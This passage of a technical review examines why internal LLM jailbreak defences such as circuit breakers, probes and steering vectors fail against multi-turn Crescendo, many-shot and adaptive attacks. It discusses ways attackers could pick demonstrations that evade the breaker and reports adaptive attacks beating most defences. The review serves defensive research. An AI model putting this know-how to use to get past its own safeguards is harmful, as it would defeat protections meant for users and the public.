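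Harmful states were also fairly easy to recognise on these prompts. Instead of rerouting them, Zou and colleagues trained probes on the same data and stopped the answer as soon as a probe flagged a token. Averaged over five conditions on Llama, attacks succeeded 9.0% of the time against a linear probe and 6.8% against a small neural network, compared with 3.1% against rerouting and 32.6% with no defence. The probes were set to refuse about as many harmless requests as the rerouted model did. However, the attacks were not optimised against the probes, so these results may overstate how well the probes work.

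The ten conditions included no conversations of several turns and no many-shot prompts. Zou and colleagues limit their main claim to single-turn conversations.

### One answer, different histories

Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025), in *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, tested the rerouted Llama-3-8B against Crescendo, an attack that escalates gradually by building on the model's replies. In one conversation, the user starts by asking how Finland defended itself in the Winter War, moves on to homemade defences, and eventually asks how the Finns made Molotov cocktails.

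The team at Microsoft chose ten harmful objectives that both the original and the rerouted model are trained to resist, and ran 20 automated Crescendo attacks on each model for each objective. An attacking model had up to ten turns to succeed and could backtrack up to ten times, and another model judged the outcome. The attacks succeeded 54.2% of the time on the rerouted model and 64.2% of the time on the original.

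Bullwinkel and colleagues contrast the 54.2% with the 3.8% average that Zou and colleagues reported for single-turn attacks. The two figures come from different requests, attacks and judges, so comparing each with its own undefended baseline is safer. Rerouting cut the success rate of the single-turn attacks by 90% and that of Crescendo by 16%.

The benefit also varied widely by objective. The attack success rate for a Molotov cocktail manual fell from 55.6% to 7.1%. For phishing emails it fell only from 83.3% to 75.0%, and for converting a firearm to automatic fire it rose from 52.9% to 62.5%. Some of these differences may be due to chance, because each objective had so few attempts. Several rates, including the 7.1%, are impossible with exactly 20 attempts, so the published figures seem to leave out some runs. Bullwinkel and colleagues also found that the automated judges didn't always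 apply their definition of success. These problems make the exact rates uncertain, but only very large errors would bring 54.2% close to the single-turn results.

To find out why the defence failed, Bullwinkel and colleagues examined five successful Crescendo attacks that they had carried out by hand. They kept the final harmful answer the same, word for word, and varied how much of the preceding conversation they gave the model. This directly tests the premise that harmful states don't depend on the prompt. If the premise is right, the activations on the answer should barely change.

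Bullwinkel and colleagues measured the change with probes, small neural networks trained to distinguish activations on the harmful examples in Zou and colleagues' dataset from activations on the retain examples. On single-turn text held back for testing, the probes were right 99.7% of the time for the original model and 99.9% for the rerouted one. The researchers then applied the probes to the harmful answers at the end of the five conversations. As they included more of the conversation, the probes labelled fewer of the answer's tokens as harmful. The largest drop usually came with the first extra exchange, though not in the firearm conversation. When the whole conversation was included, the activations on the answer were closer to those on the benign examples than to those on the harmful ones, in both models.

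Replacing the conversation with a blunt request for the same content sharply raised the share of tokens labelled harmful. The answer's text was identical in both cases, so the difference came from the context alone. A defence that detects the harmful state after the blunt request can miss it after the conversation.

In the first of two further experiments on which parts of the conversation mattered, Bullwinkel and colleagues put the whole history into one user message, without the markers that show which words came from the assistant. The probe results were nearly identical, and the single message usually still produced the harmful answer. So the effect doesn't depend on the model having written the earlier replies. Bullwinkel and colleagues call the single-message version impractical because the attacker has to write those replies, but many-shot attackers do that anyway.

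In the second experiment, they masked the assistant's earlier replies so that the model could not use them when processing the final answer. In some conversations, including one about methamphetamine, the probes then labelled more of the answer as harmful, which suggests that the earlier replies had helped make the answer look benign. In others, masking made much less difference, and the user's messages probably accounted for most of the effect.

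### How far the probes can be trusted

Five conversations are a small sample, and all five were successful attacks. Without failed attacks for comparison, we can't tell whether successful attacks have lower harmfulness readings than failed ones.

The probes may also respond to something other than harm. They were trained only on single-turn text, which differs from a long conversation in many ways, so an activation that no longer resembles the harmful training examples may just be unfamiliar. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge this problem. The probes' high accuracy scores don't rule this out, partly because the researchers appear to have split individual tokens at random between training and testing. Tokens from the same answer could then appear in both sets, which would make the test easier.

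Circuit breakers learned from the same single-turn examples as the probes. If a conversation moves the activations out of the region those examples cover, rerouting may fail whether or not the model still represents the answer as harmful somewhere else. Repairing the defence does depend on whether such a representation remains, because training can only reroute a harmful state that differs in some way from harmless ones.

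### Whether the signal of harm disappears

In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, presented at the EACL conference, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026) studied how jailbreak prompts affect a model's internal states, using 352 harmful requests and 26 kinds of jailbreak. They built a harmfulness direction from the difference between harmful requests and harmless rewrites of them. In most of the models they tested, effective jailbreaks lowered the activation's alignment with this direction at the end of the request, which they call a reduction in perceived harmfulness. The reduction was weakest in MPT-7B, an older chat model.

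Jailbreaks that lowered perceived harmfulness more were not reliably more successful. To test how much this reduction contributed, Ball and colleagues built a steering vector for each kind of jailbreak from the difference between requests with and without it, then subtracted that vector while the model processed other jailbreaks that had previously worked. On Vicuna-13B, only 2.3% of them still succeeded. When they first removed the harmfulness direction from the vectors, 48.0% succeeded, compared with 66.2% for a random vector of the same length. On Llama-3-8B, removing the direction raised the success rate from 2.5% to 35.4%, compared with 85.3% for a random vector. On MPT-7B, removing it made almost no difference. Lowering perceived harmfulness therefore seems to be a large part of how these jailbreaks work in most models, but not the only part.

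*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) reports that some jailbreaks suppress the refusal signal while the model still represents the request as harmful, though persuasive prompts sometimes made it represent a harmful request as harmless. *HARC* (2026) proposes that recognition of harm may persist in the tokens of the answer even after an attack has got past refusal at the prompt. Such persistence would suit circuit breakers, since rerouting needs only the signal of harm and not the refusal signal. *In-Context Representation Hijacking* (2025) shows that context can also change how a model represents an individual word.

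*The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (Husieva and Alvarez, 2026) most directly challenges the findings on Crescendo. They studied three multi-turn attacks on three models of about 8 to 9 billion parameters, measuring activations at the end of the user's message. They used AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful conversation scores higher along a direction than a randomly chosen benign one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Harmful conversations became easier to tell from benign ones as the attacks went on. Putting the conversation into a single message generally weakened this separation, whereas Bullwinkel and colleagues had seen almost no change.

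The results are compatible because the two teams measured different things. Bullwinkel and colleagues applied single-turn probes to the answer. Husieva and Alvarez found the clearest signal using directions built from the final turns of multi-turn attacks, and directions built from single requests were less consistent. Both findings make sense if conversations carry a signal of harm that defences don't learn to recognise from single-turn training. Rerouting could then work in conversations if the training data included them.

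Husieva and Alvarez suggest that the signal may grow because later messages ask for harmful content more openly. They also derived their multi-turn direction by comparing attack conversations with benign dialogues, so it may partly reflect the style of an attack. They tested no defence, and their analysis is correlational.

### Training on conversations

A few months before the Crescendo analysis, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025; not the group behind activation capping) had trained circuit breakers on multi-turn data in *X-Boundary*. They took harmful queries from SafeMTData, a set of 1,680 multi-turn dialogues written for safety training, paired them with harmful answers, and added the pairs to the examples for rerouting.

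This version reduced the success of three multi-turn attacks on Llama-3-8B but made the model refuse many more harmless requests. PHTest, like OR-Bench, consists of harmless requests that look harmful.

| Llama-3-8B | ActorAttack success | RedQueen success | Crescendo success | OR-Bench refusals | PHTest refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added defence | 58.5% | 25.0% | 34.0% | 8.0% | 13.7% |
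| Circuit breakers, multi-turn data | 16.5% | 0.5% | 10.0% | 36.0% | 52.0% |
| X-Boundary | 16.5% | 1.0% | 10.0% | 8.0% | 28.7% |

Lu, Liu and colleagues traced the refusals to borderline requests, such as a question about how methamphetamine harms the body. The activations on these lie close to the activations on harmful requests, so rerouting affects both. X-Boundary adds a third loss to separate them. Let *x*_ref be a refusal of a harmful request and *x*_b a borderline but safe exchange. The loss is

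$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sep}} \;=\; \text{ReLU}\Big(\cos\big(h'(x_{\text{ref}}),\; h(x_b)\big)\Big)$$

It pushes the states for refusals until they are perpendicular to the states for borderline exchanges. In this training setup, most harmful states end up near the refusal states, so moving the refusal states away from the borderline ones moves the harmful states too. The refusal rate returned to 8.0% on OR-Bench, with almost no loss of protection, but remained about twice the original rate on PHTest. The pattern was similar on Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, where X-Boundary lowered protection against each attack by one to four percentage points and greatly reduced refusals.

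So rerouting can be made to work against multi-turn attacks, at least the kinds in this test. It is harder to tell how much of the gain comes from the multi-turn data, because the main comparison has no version trained only on single-turn data. The Crescendo results also can't be compared directly with the 54.2% from Bullwinkel and colleagues. Crescendo succeeded 34.0% of the time against the undefended Llama-3-8B in one study and 64.2% in the other, so the attacks or the judging must have differed considerably.

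The test of generalisation is also fairly easy. SafeMTData and ActorAttack come from the same earlier paper, so the results on RedQueen and Crescendo are more informative. But Husieva and Alvarez compared the harmfulness directions of three attacks and found that those for Crescendo and ActorAttack were the most similar, while the direction for X-Teaming was closer to perpendicular to both. If rerouting carries over to similar attacks, training on dialogues related to ActorAttack should therefore give good results on Crescendo. X-Teaming would be a harder test because its direction is less similar.

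Training on conversations also gives up part of the original argument. Zou and colleagues hoped that a defender could cover the harmful outputs and ignore the prompts. If the model's internal states for the same answer differ depending on the preceding conversation, the defender has to sample conversations too, and attackers can keep inventing new ones.

### Openly harmful demonstrations

A Crescendo conversation looks harmless until near the end, which seems to keep the model's activations in the benign region. In a many-shot prompt, by contrast, every demonstration is usually openly harmful and looks much like the short examples in the circuit breaker training set. Zou and colleagues applied the rerouting loss to the user's text as well as the assistant's, so a demonstration might trigger the rerouting while the model is still processing the prompt.

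They saw something like this in their prefilling experiments. When they began the answer with the opening words of a drug recipe, the rerouted Llama's activations started to diverge from the original's during those words, before the model had written anything, as did Mistral's. When they broke up the drug's name with hyphens, however, rerouting began in Mistral only after it had started to write. Openly harmful text in the context can therefore trigger rerouting. But the text in these experiments was the start of the answer, whereas an attacker's demonstrations are finished exchanges followed by a new request.

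If demonstrations activate the circuit breaker, rerouting could make the log odds rise more slowly as demonstrations are added, which a fixed steering vector cannot do under the additive formula. With the made-up constants used earlier, if rerouting removed nine-tenths of what the demonstrations contribute, the log odds would be −6 + 0.1√*N*, and the odds would be even at 3,600 demonstrations instead of 36.

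The opposite could also happen, because the demonstrations are themselves context for everything that follows them. If the drift towards the benign region that Chen and colleagues saw in the SafeEnd work also affects later demonstrations, the breaker might catch the first few and miss the rest. The slope would then be shallow at first and steepen as the prompt grew, so a test with only a few demonstrations would make the defence look better than it is.

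An attacker could also choose demonstrations that the circuit breaker is less likely to catch. They don't have to match the request, so they could come from categories that the breaker's training covered poorly, or be too mild to trigger it. The final answer would still have to get past the breaker, but the earlier context might have changed the model's internal states during that answer, as it did in the Crescendo conversations.

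A breaker that trips on harmful text anywhere in the prompt would disrupt some legitimate requests. For example, a moderator who pasted in a batch of abusive messages and asked for a summary might get gibberish. Over-refusal benchmarks would not reveal this problem because they consist mostly of short requests.

Searches found no study that measures circuit breakers across shot counts. The closest result is in *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks* (2025), which tested circuit breakers on Llama-3-8B against optimised strings of 5 to 120 tokens at the end of the request. GCG succeeded 3% to 7% of the time and BEAST, another attack of this type, 9% to 17%, with the highest rates among the longer strings. A string of 120 tokens is no longer than a few short demonstrations, and it works by a different mechanism.

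*Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) presents a rival internal defence, which trains models to behave well even when an adversary disturbs their activations. The paper tests many-shot prompts only in combination with GCG, and this combined attack succeeded against the undefended Llama-3-8B 16.5% of the time. One success rate per model cannot show whether a defence changes the slope.

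The missing experiment would not be difficult, because the rerouted Llama-3-8B is publicly available and Ackerman and Panickssery have already worked out a suitable procedure. They chose 100 target questions and raised the number of demonstrations from 0 to 48 in steps of two. Each longer prompt kept the demonstrations from the shorter one, so the prompts differed only in what was added. On a rerouted model, the probability of the harmful answer could fall simply because the model had stopped writing sensible text. Researchers would therefore also need to judge the answers themselves and run matching prompts with harmless demonstrations, to check that the model could still learn from its context.

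## Whether demonstrations and steering act on the same internal quantity

Defensive steering can undo the shift that demonstrations cause in a model's activations only if it acts along the direction of that shift, at a layer where the shift has already occurred. Suppose a prompt contains a hundred demonstrations that give away endings, and they move the activation 5 units along the direction from discretion to spoiling. Steering it 5 units back removes the shift. If the demonstrations moved it 5 units in a perpendicular direction, the same steering would not reduce the shift at all. It might still make the model more discreet, but only by outweighing the attack's effect on the final answer.

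Bigelow and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B at layer 12 of 32, where their vectors worked best. The choice of layer matters for a defence because every layer can attend to earlier tokens again. If layers after the correction attend to the demonstrations, they can bring back the attack's influence.

Defences that strengthen as the attack grows depend most on this overlap. Activation capping and AdaSteer respond only to movement along their own directions. In the earlier example of a leaky cap, the cap did worse than a fixed push when enough of the attack bypassed it. Nobody knows how much of a real attack would bypass these two defences. A fixed push depends less on the overlap because it doesn't measure anything, but without overlap it leaves the attack's internal effect intact.

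### A harmful request that drifts

The best evidence for overlap comes from the SafeEnd work, where Chen and colleagues found that the activation of a harmful request drifts towards the benign region as harmful demonstrations are added. They applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, to activations from a balanced set of isolated harmful and benign prompts. They then plotted the final-token activation of a fixed harmful request after 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 harmful demonstrations, using the top two directions as axes.

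In both Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, each cluster's centre was closer to the benign region than the previous cluster's, and at 16 demonstrations the whole cluster was on the benign side. Chen and colleagues conclude that each demonstration adds a small, consistent displacement. If that displacement lies along the defender's steering direction, steering the opposite way could cancel it.

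However, a plot with two axes hides movement in every other direction, and Llama-3.1-8B's activations have 4,096 dimensions. If the demonstrations moved an activation by 10 units in total but only 3 units within the plane of the plot, it would also have moved about 9.5 units perpendicular to that plane, which the plot would not show. *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* (2026) uses a similar two-component projection to separate refusals from compliance. It describes the result as "directional evidence, not a causal test" and warns that two components may miss some of the relevant information.

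Some of the drift may also be unrelated to harm. A prompt with 16 demonstrations is much longer than the isolated prompts used to define the axes. Chen and colleagues also standardised their demonstrations, so that every question began with "How can I" and every answer was a bulleted list. After 16 of these, the activation may partly reflect the high probability that another bulleted list comes next. Placing harmless demonstrations of the same length and format before the same harmful request would show how much of the drift comes from harmful content, but the paper reports no such control.

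The position in the plot also poorly predicts the model's behaviour. Qwen's cluster had crossed to the benign side by 16 demonstrations, yet 32 demonstrations jailbroke the model on at most 39.5% of HarmBench requests. The plotted request may have been unusually easy to jailbreak. Otherwise, Qwen must often refuse requests whose activations have crossed to the benign side.

Comparing successful and failed attacks with the same number of demonstrations would help settle this. *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* (2026) makes a similar comparison for models that take images as well as text. It reports that successful attacks shifted activations in the middle and deep layers further than refused ones did, while benign inputs caused almost no shift. But it does not cover many-shot attacks.

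### The fine-tuning account

Chen and colleagues explain the drift by treating the demonstrations as temporary fine-tuning. Real fine-tuning changes the weights θ in small steps that lower the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the harmful answers. On their account, the context has a similar effect and shifts the activation *Z*(*x*) of a request *x* by about

$$\Delta Z(x) \;\approx\; -\,\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \nabla_\theta Z(x)\,\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_i$$

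Here 𝓛ᵢ is the loss on the *i*-th demonstration, η is the step size, and ∇_θ*Z*(*x*) describes how the activation changes with the weights.

This formula gives the shift a direction, but the shift does not grow with the number of demonstrations, because dividing the sum of *N* terms by *N* makes it an average. If each demonstration contributes 1 unit in roughly the same direction, the shift is about 1 unit whether there is one demonstration or 256. Extra demonstrations only make the average less noisy, so the theory does not explain the growth it was meant to explain.

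Dropping the division by *N* would make the shift rise in proportion to *N*, whereas real many-shot attacks gain less from each extra demonstration. Letting η vary with *N* could match the measured curve, but the growth would then be fitted to the data rather than predicted by the theory. Keeping the division also spoils the comparison with fine-tuning. The paper's fine-tuning equation has a sum with no such division, so the context would match it only if the learning rate shrank as the dataset grew.

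The derivation also assumes that the change is small enough to ignore everything beyond the first-order term. In the formula as printed, the neglected remainder sums over the demonstrations without dividing by *N*. The bound on the error can therefore grow as demonstrations are added while the main term stays the same size, which makes the approximation least reliable for the longest prompts. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the approximation doesn't capture every detail of the architecture or of safety training.

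The measured drift doesn't depend on this derivation, so it could be real even if the theory is wrong. But a defender can't use the theory to work out how strongly to steer the model against 256 demonstrations.

### States that no prompt produces

The main argument against overlap between demonstrations and steering comes from *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026). The paper studies the function that maps each prompt to the activations it produces, which would be surjective if every possible activation came from some prompt. Mishra and colleagues prove that, with probability one over the random draw of the model's initial weights, no prompt can exactly reproduce steered activations. They use an earlier result about training to extend the claim to trained models.

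A context window has a limited length, so there are finitely many prompts, and their activations are isolated points in a continuous space. Adding a steering vector moves one of these points, and the probability that it lands exactly on another is zero. To prove this, Mishra and colleagues treat the squared distance between a steered activation and an unsteered one as a function of the model's weights. This function is real-analytic (a strict form of smoothness), so it is zero either for all weights or only on a set of weights with probability zero. They can rule out the first case by finding one choice of weights that gives a non-zero distance.

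The result holds for difference-of-means vectors, even though the weights determine both the vector and the activations. Another theorem shows that even if a vector is chosen so that the steered activation equals another prompt's activation at one token, the two almost surely differ at the next.

A steering vector of this kind therefore can't return an attacked model to exactly the state it would have been in without the demonstrations. But the theorem sets no minimum distance, so a prompt could still come very close to a steered state. Mishra and colleagues leave the question of closeness to future work.

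Exact equality is also too strict a test of whether two influences work in the same way. The proof builds on an earlier theorem that two different prompts almost surely never produce the same activations. Under this test, even two paraphrases of the same question would count as working through different mechanisms.

### The distance experiment

Mishra and colleagues also compared demonstrations and steering in three small open models, Llama 3.2 1B, Gemma 3 1B and Qwen 2.5 0.5B. They steered each model away from refusal, collected its harmful answers and used them as demonstrations. Then, for each of ten harmful requests, they ran the model twice on the same text, the request followed by a harmful answer, once with steering and no demonstrations, and once with up to 64 demonstrations in front and no steering. They measured the straight-line distance between the two runs' activations, token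 by token.

If demonstrations led to the steered state, the distance between a model's activations and the steered ones should shrink with more demonstrations. In Llama, this distance was smallest with no demonstrations and rose as Mishra and colleagues added them. In Qwen and Gemma, it hardly changed and did not shrink. The paper plots these distances without stating their values. With 32 and 64 demonstrations, Llama often stopped refusing, even though its activations had moved further from the steered ones. Mishra and colleagues conclude that demonstrations and steering produce similar behaviour by different means.

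Some of these jailbreaks may not be real, because the scoring counted any answer without a common refusal phrase as a success. When Mishra and colleagues asked for a program to hack into a secure network, Llama with 64 demonstrations offered a "social media program to promote a secure network", which would not help anyone hack a network. In *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026), the success rate depended heavily on the scoring method. With Gemma-2-2B steered away from refusal at two strengths, phrase matching gave success rates of 82% and 91%, while HarmBench's judge gave 50% for both, though the test had only 22 requests.

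The choice of distance as a measure is a more serious problem. Let *s* be the length of the steering shift, *p* the distance that the demonstrations move the activation in the same direction, and *q* the distance they move it in all other directions. The distance *D* between the two activations is then given by

$$D^2 = (s-p)^2 + q^2$$

With no demonstrations, *D* equals *s*, provided the vector acts only at the layer where the distance is measured. Suppose *s* is 4, and the demonstrations move the activation 4 units along the steering direction and 10 units perpendicular to it. *D* then rises from 4 to 10, even though the demonstrations move the activation as far along the steering direction as steering does.

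Sixty-four extra exchanges change a prompt's topic, format and length, so we should expect a large *q*. The experiment shows that demonstrations change much that steering does not, but it cannot show whether they also move the model along the steering direction.

Another experiment in the same paper suggests that total distance is a poor guide to behaviour. Mishra and colleagues tried to turn steered activations back into text by testing every token in the vocabulary at each position. They found no match, even for the first token. When they picked the nearest token each time, they usually recovered the original request, and the model responded to it as it would without steering. The steered activations were therefore closer to those of the original request than to any alternative in the search, yet this fairly small movement in the right direction had changed whether the model complied or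 refused.

A defence can stop a text attack and still fail against steering. Forcing Llama-3-8B-Instruct to begin its answer with "Here" made it comply 92.8% of the time, and steering made it comply 99.0% of the time. After latent adversarial training, the "Here" attack never worked, but steering still succeeded 91.0% of the time. The two attacks may act on different internal quantities, only one of which the training protected. They may also act on the same quantity, with steering changing it more. The "Here" attack contains no demonstrations, so this result may not apply to attacks that do.

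### Vectors built from many-shot prompts

The derivation of the additive formula assumes that demonstrations raise the weight on the persona's direction and that steering adds *m* to the same weight. But Bigelow and colleagues fitted the formula to the probabilities of the model's answers, which don't show where in the model the two effects arise.

In an exploratory appendix, they looked more closely at the activations, using Llama-3.1-8B and the psychopathy questions. Their usual steering vector comes from single questions with contrasting answers. Here they also built vectors from prompts with up to 128 examples before the question. Adding one example made the vector much longer and sharply reduced its cosine similarity to the usual one, so it pointed in a clearly different direction. With more examples, the length grew slowly in most layers.

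Bigelow and colleagues then rescaled the vectors to equal length and steered with them. The many-shot vectors had a weaker effect than the usual vector, though the effect grew slightly with the number of examples. The researchers call this counterintuitive and don't explain it. If demonstrations worked only by moving the activation along the steering direction, a vector built from many demonstrations should be at least as effective as the usual one.

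Rescaling could explain this result even if demonstrations and steering act on overlapping quantities. Suppose the usual vector is (1, 0) and only the first coordinate affects the persona. Suppose a many-shot vector is (3, 4), where the second coordinate comes from other differences between long prompts. Before rescaling, the many-shot vector moves the activation three times as far along the first coordinate as the usual vector does. Rescaled to length 1, it becomes (0.6, 0.8) and has only 60% of the usual vector's effect, even though it contains the same useful component.

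The appendix also doesn't make clear whether the two sets of prompts contained opposing examples or the same ones. If the same examples came before both answers, the subtraction would remove most of what the demonstrations contributed, and we could learn little from the vectors about a many-shot attack.

Other work confirms that vectors can point in different directions and still have similar effects. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) compares vectors built from the same datasets with different kinds of prompt, including prompts with five examples. Their cosine similarities ranged from 0.07 to 0.86, but when one kind of vector worked well on a dataset, the others tended to as well. The agreement was much weaker on individual questions, where results from the five-example vectors often ranked in the opposite order to the rest. *Steer Like the LLM*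 (2026) covers steering methods that imitate the effect of a written instruction. Their vectors had little in common, even at layers where they produced activations that closely matched the instruction's.

### Additive effects without a shared mechanism

The additive formula could hold even if demonstrations and steering act on different quantities inside the model. The model scores possible next tokens from the final total in the residual stream. Suppose one group of components copies the pattern of earlier answers, while another responds to the persona that the defender is steering against. If neither group affects the other, their contributions to the log odds of "Yes" over "No" will roughly add up. We therefore can't tell from the formula's close fit to the answers whether demonstrations and steering act separately or along a shared direction.

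Even if demonstrations and steering move activations along the same direction, their effects may not add. Later layers may respond weakly to a small movement and strongly to a large one, in which case the effect of steering depends on how far the demonstrations have already moved the activation. The departures from additivity that Li and colleagues saw in two Qwen3 models therefore don't prove that demonstrations and steering act through separate routes.

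Mishra and colleagues call the Bayesian account a useful abstraction but deny that steering and in-context learning are the same mechanism. Both papers could be right, since Bigelow and colleagues predict answer probabilities and Mishra and colleagues compare whole activations.

Demonstrations and steering seem more likely to overlap partially in what they act on than fully or not at all. Steering reproduced only part of the effect of context in the grid-and-ring experiment, and its effect faded faster than that of a real record in the coin-toss experiment. Chen, Wang and colleagues found another sign of partial overlap when the learned steering field, early in its training on Llama-3-8B, could not bring many real jailbreak activations back to the refusal region within the allowed number of steps. None of these results measures the overlap for harmful demonstrations.

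Even if demonstrations and steering act through separate routes, steering may be enough to defend a yes/no answer, because only the total log odds matter. But harmful instructions take hundreds of tokens, and the influence of the demonstrations may rise and fall over that length. Steering of a fixed strength that outweighs this influence at the first token may be too weak at the fiftieth.

Attacks can also differ in how they affect a model's internal directions. In *HARC*, projections at layer 27 show that DAN, which tells the model to play an unrestricted character, activates the harm direction but suppresses the refusal direction. PAIR does the reverse, and CodeAttack, which disguises the request as code, suppresses both. Steering along one direction could therefore counter some attacks and miss others. The comparison does not include many-shot prompts, so it doesn't show which pattern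 they follow.

### Splitting the shift

A more direct experiment would split the shift that demonstrations cause into a part along the defender's direction and a remainder. Let *C_N* be a context with *N* demonstrations, *h* the final-token activation at the layer where the defence acts, and *v̂* the defence's direction scaled to length 1. The shift and its two parts are

$$\delta_N = h(C_N, x) - h(x), \qquad \delta_N = (\delta_N\cdot \hat v)\,\hat v + r_N$$

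where *r_N* is the remainder, perpendicular to *v̂*.

The researchers would first add the whole shift to the activation of the bare request. If the model then complied about as often as it does under the real attack, this layer and token would capture most of the attack's effect. If not, the demonstrations must also work through other layers or positions. The researchers would then add each part on its own and record how much it raises the log odds of compliance.

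The researchers would then run the reverse test on the full attack prompt, removing one part at a time. This test matters more for defence, because the demonstrations are still in the context and later layers can use them again. If removing the part along *v̂* restored refusal, a cap on that direction should work. If the model kept complying until they removed the remainder, the cap would be on the wrong direction.

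The part of the shift along *v̂* could be small and still matter. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, the part along a random direction is typically about 1/64 of the shift's length. A part one tenth of the length would be well above chance and could cause most of the compliance.

Repeating the test at each number of demonstrations would show whether the balance between the part along *v̂* and the rest changes as the attack grows. If the part along *v̂* stopped growing after 16 demonstrations while compliance kept rising, the later demonstrations would be raising compliance in some other way. A cap tested only on short attacks would then look much safer than it is.

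A limited search found no work from 2026 that runs this test on many-shot attacks. The closest precedent is *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026), which removes one component from a set of steering vectors and steers again with the remainder. This consistently weakened the steering, so the component caused part of the effect. Ball and colleagues similarly removed the harmfulness direction from their jailbreak vectors, but they didn't vary the number of demonstrations.

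The test needs two controls: harmless demonstrations of the same length and format, to show how much of the shift comes from a long prompt alone, and random directions, to show how easily any disturbance changes the answer. Changes in an activation's norm (its length as a vector) can also distort the comparison, since transformers rescale activations before using them. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) gives a way to separate the norm from the activation's angle to the steering direction.

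Researchers would also need to measure refusals of harmless requests, because a direction that works for detecting attacks may work poorly for steering. In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026), a monitor reading the harm representation in Qwen2.5-1.5B caught every harmful request under a prefilling attack, with no false alarms. Steering along the harm direction restored refusal on 71% to 83% of the harmful requests at the best settings, but also made the model refuse 40% to 50% of harmless ones.

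Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, trained 150 small models and compared how often each failed to refuse the same jailbreak prompts. The correlation in failure rates was 0.984 between models that shared a pretraining run, but 0.811 between models from separate runs on the same data. The share of an attack that passes through a given direction may also vary between runs. If it does, a developer would have to measure it again for each new model, even when the training data stays the same.

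## Whether fixed defences survive attackers who adapt to them

Most of the success rates given so far come from attacks that predate the defence. Once a developer has fixed a defence's directions, thresholds or weights, an attacker can study it and look for prompts that get past it. Several internal defences that had almost stopped standard attacks did far worse against attackers who adapted, though a few recent designs have resisted them better. All of this evidence comes from short strings and single prompts, so we can only infer what an adaptive attacker could do with demonstrations.

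### What standard attacks leave out

A test with standard attacks estimates how often prompts from a fixed collection succeed, but an attacker needs only one prompt that works. In the detective-novel example, suppose a steering vector stops 99 of every 100 prompts in a public collection. An attacker can send variations of those prompts, see which ones bring the model closest to naming the killer, and vary them further.

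Persistence alone makes a large difference. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

With *p* at 1%, the chance that at least one of 160 attempts succeeds is 80%. Real attempts are not independent, and some requests may have no chance of succeeding, which would lower the figure. An attacker who learns from each failure would raise it.

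In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection (instructions hidden in material that the model is asked to process). The original papers had mostly reported attack success rates near zero, but the team's adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. These rates can't be used to rank the defences, because the team used different benchmarks and picked the attack they expected to work best on each defence.

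### Attackers who see only text and outputs

One of the 12 defences was circuit breakers, a retraining method meant to stop harmful internal states from producing harmful output. Nasr and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train an attacking model. In each session, it had five rounds to write a prompt, receive the defended model's answer and a score, and try again. They ran 32 sessions per request, for a total of 160 attempts at each. The attack succeeded on 100% of HarmBench requests. Zou and colleagues had reported an average attack success rate of 3.8% against circuit breakers, across ten kinds of attack on Llama-3-8B.

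The earlier Crescendo results suggested that circuit breakers were weak mainly against attacks that build gradually over a conversation. The new result shows that optimised single prompts can defeat them too. This kind of attack needs a score after every attempt, which an ordinary user would have to supply, perhaps by asking another model to judge the answers. Automated judges can be fooled, so the team checked the successful attacks by hand.

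Defences that add safety text did no better. One called Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, so the trusted text comes last, as it does in SafeEnd. Standard attacks succeeded against it as little as 1% of the time, but an adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time. Putting trusted text last therefore does not guarantee protection, though SafeEnd might hold up better because it adds a refusal, whereas Prompt Sandwiching repeats a task and guards against injection.

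The best counter-evidence comes from *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (Shah, Brinkmann and Angell, 2026). Their method, ACT, uses pairs of prompts, each made up of a plain harmful request and a disguised version of it. It trains the model so that its activations on the disguised version match the original model's activations on the plain one in the last few tokens before the answer. About 100 pairs per model were enough. Shah, Brinkmann and Angell then trained a separate attacker against each defended model, again using only answers and scores. Attacks succeeded nearly 100% of the time on all five undefended models, but almost never on three of the five with ACT.

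ACT may have done so much better than circuit breakers because it is a stronger defence or because it faced a weaker attacker. Shah and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter model as the attacker, while Nasr and colleagues used an unnamed closed-source model with no safety training. Running both attackers against both defences would help settle this.

ACT was less reliable against prompt injection, where the adaptive attack still succeeded 37.0% of the time on GPT-OSS-20B and neither of the study's two defences held on Gemma-4-E4B. The second defence, BCT, trains the model's written outputs instead of its activations. On GPT-OSS-20B, BCT did better than ACT in the standard tests, where attacks on one benchmark succeeded 4.4% of the time compared with 29.6% for ACT, but it did worse under adaptive attack, which succeeded 57.4% of the time.

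A fixed steering vector can reproduce much of what ACT training does. On Qwen3-8B, Shah and colleagues averaged the difference between the trained and untrained models' activations and used it as a steering vector. At the highest strength, adding it made the untrained model refuse almost all jailbreaks, along with about 21% of harmless prompts. Subtracting it from the trained model's activations made that model comply again. Shah and colleagues did not train an attacker against the steered model, so the vector may not share ACT's robustness.

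### Attackers who know the internals

A better-informed attacker still types ordinary text but uses the model's weights and the defence's settings to choose that text. Anyone who holds the weights could switch a steering defence off, so tests against this attacker matter mainly as a worst case for models that a company hosts. They also matter because prompts optimised on one model sometimes work on another.

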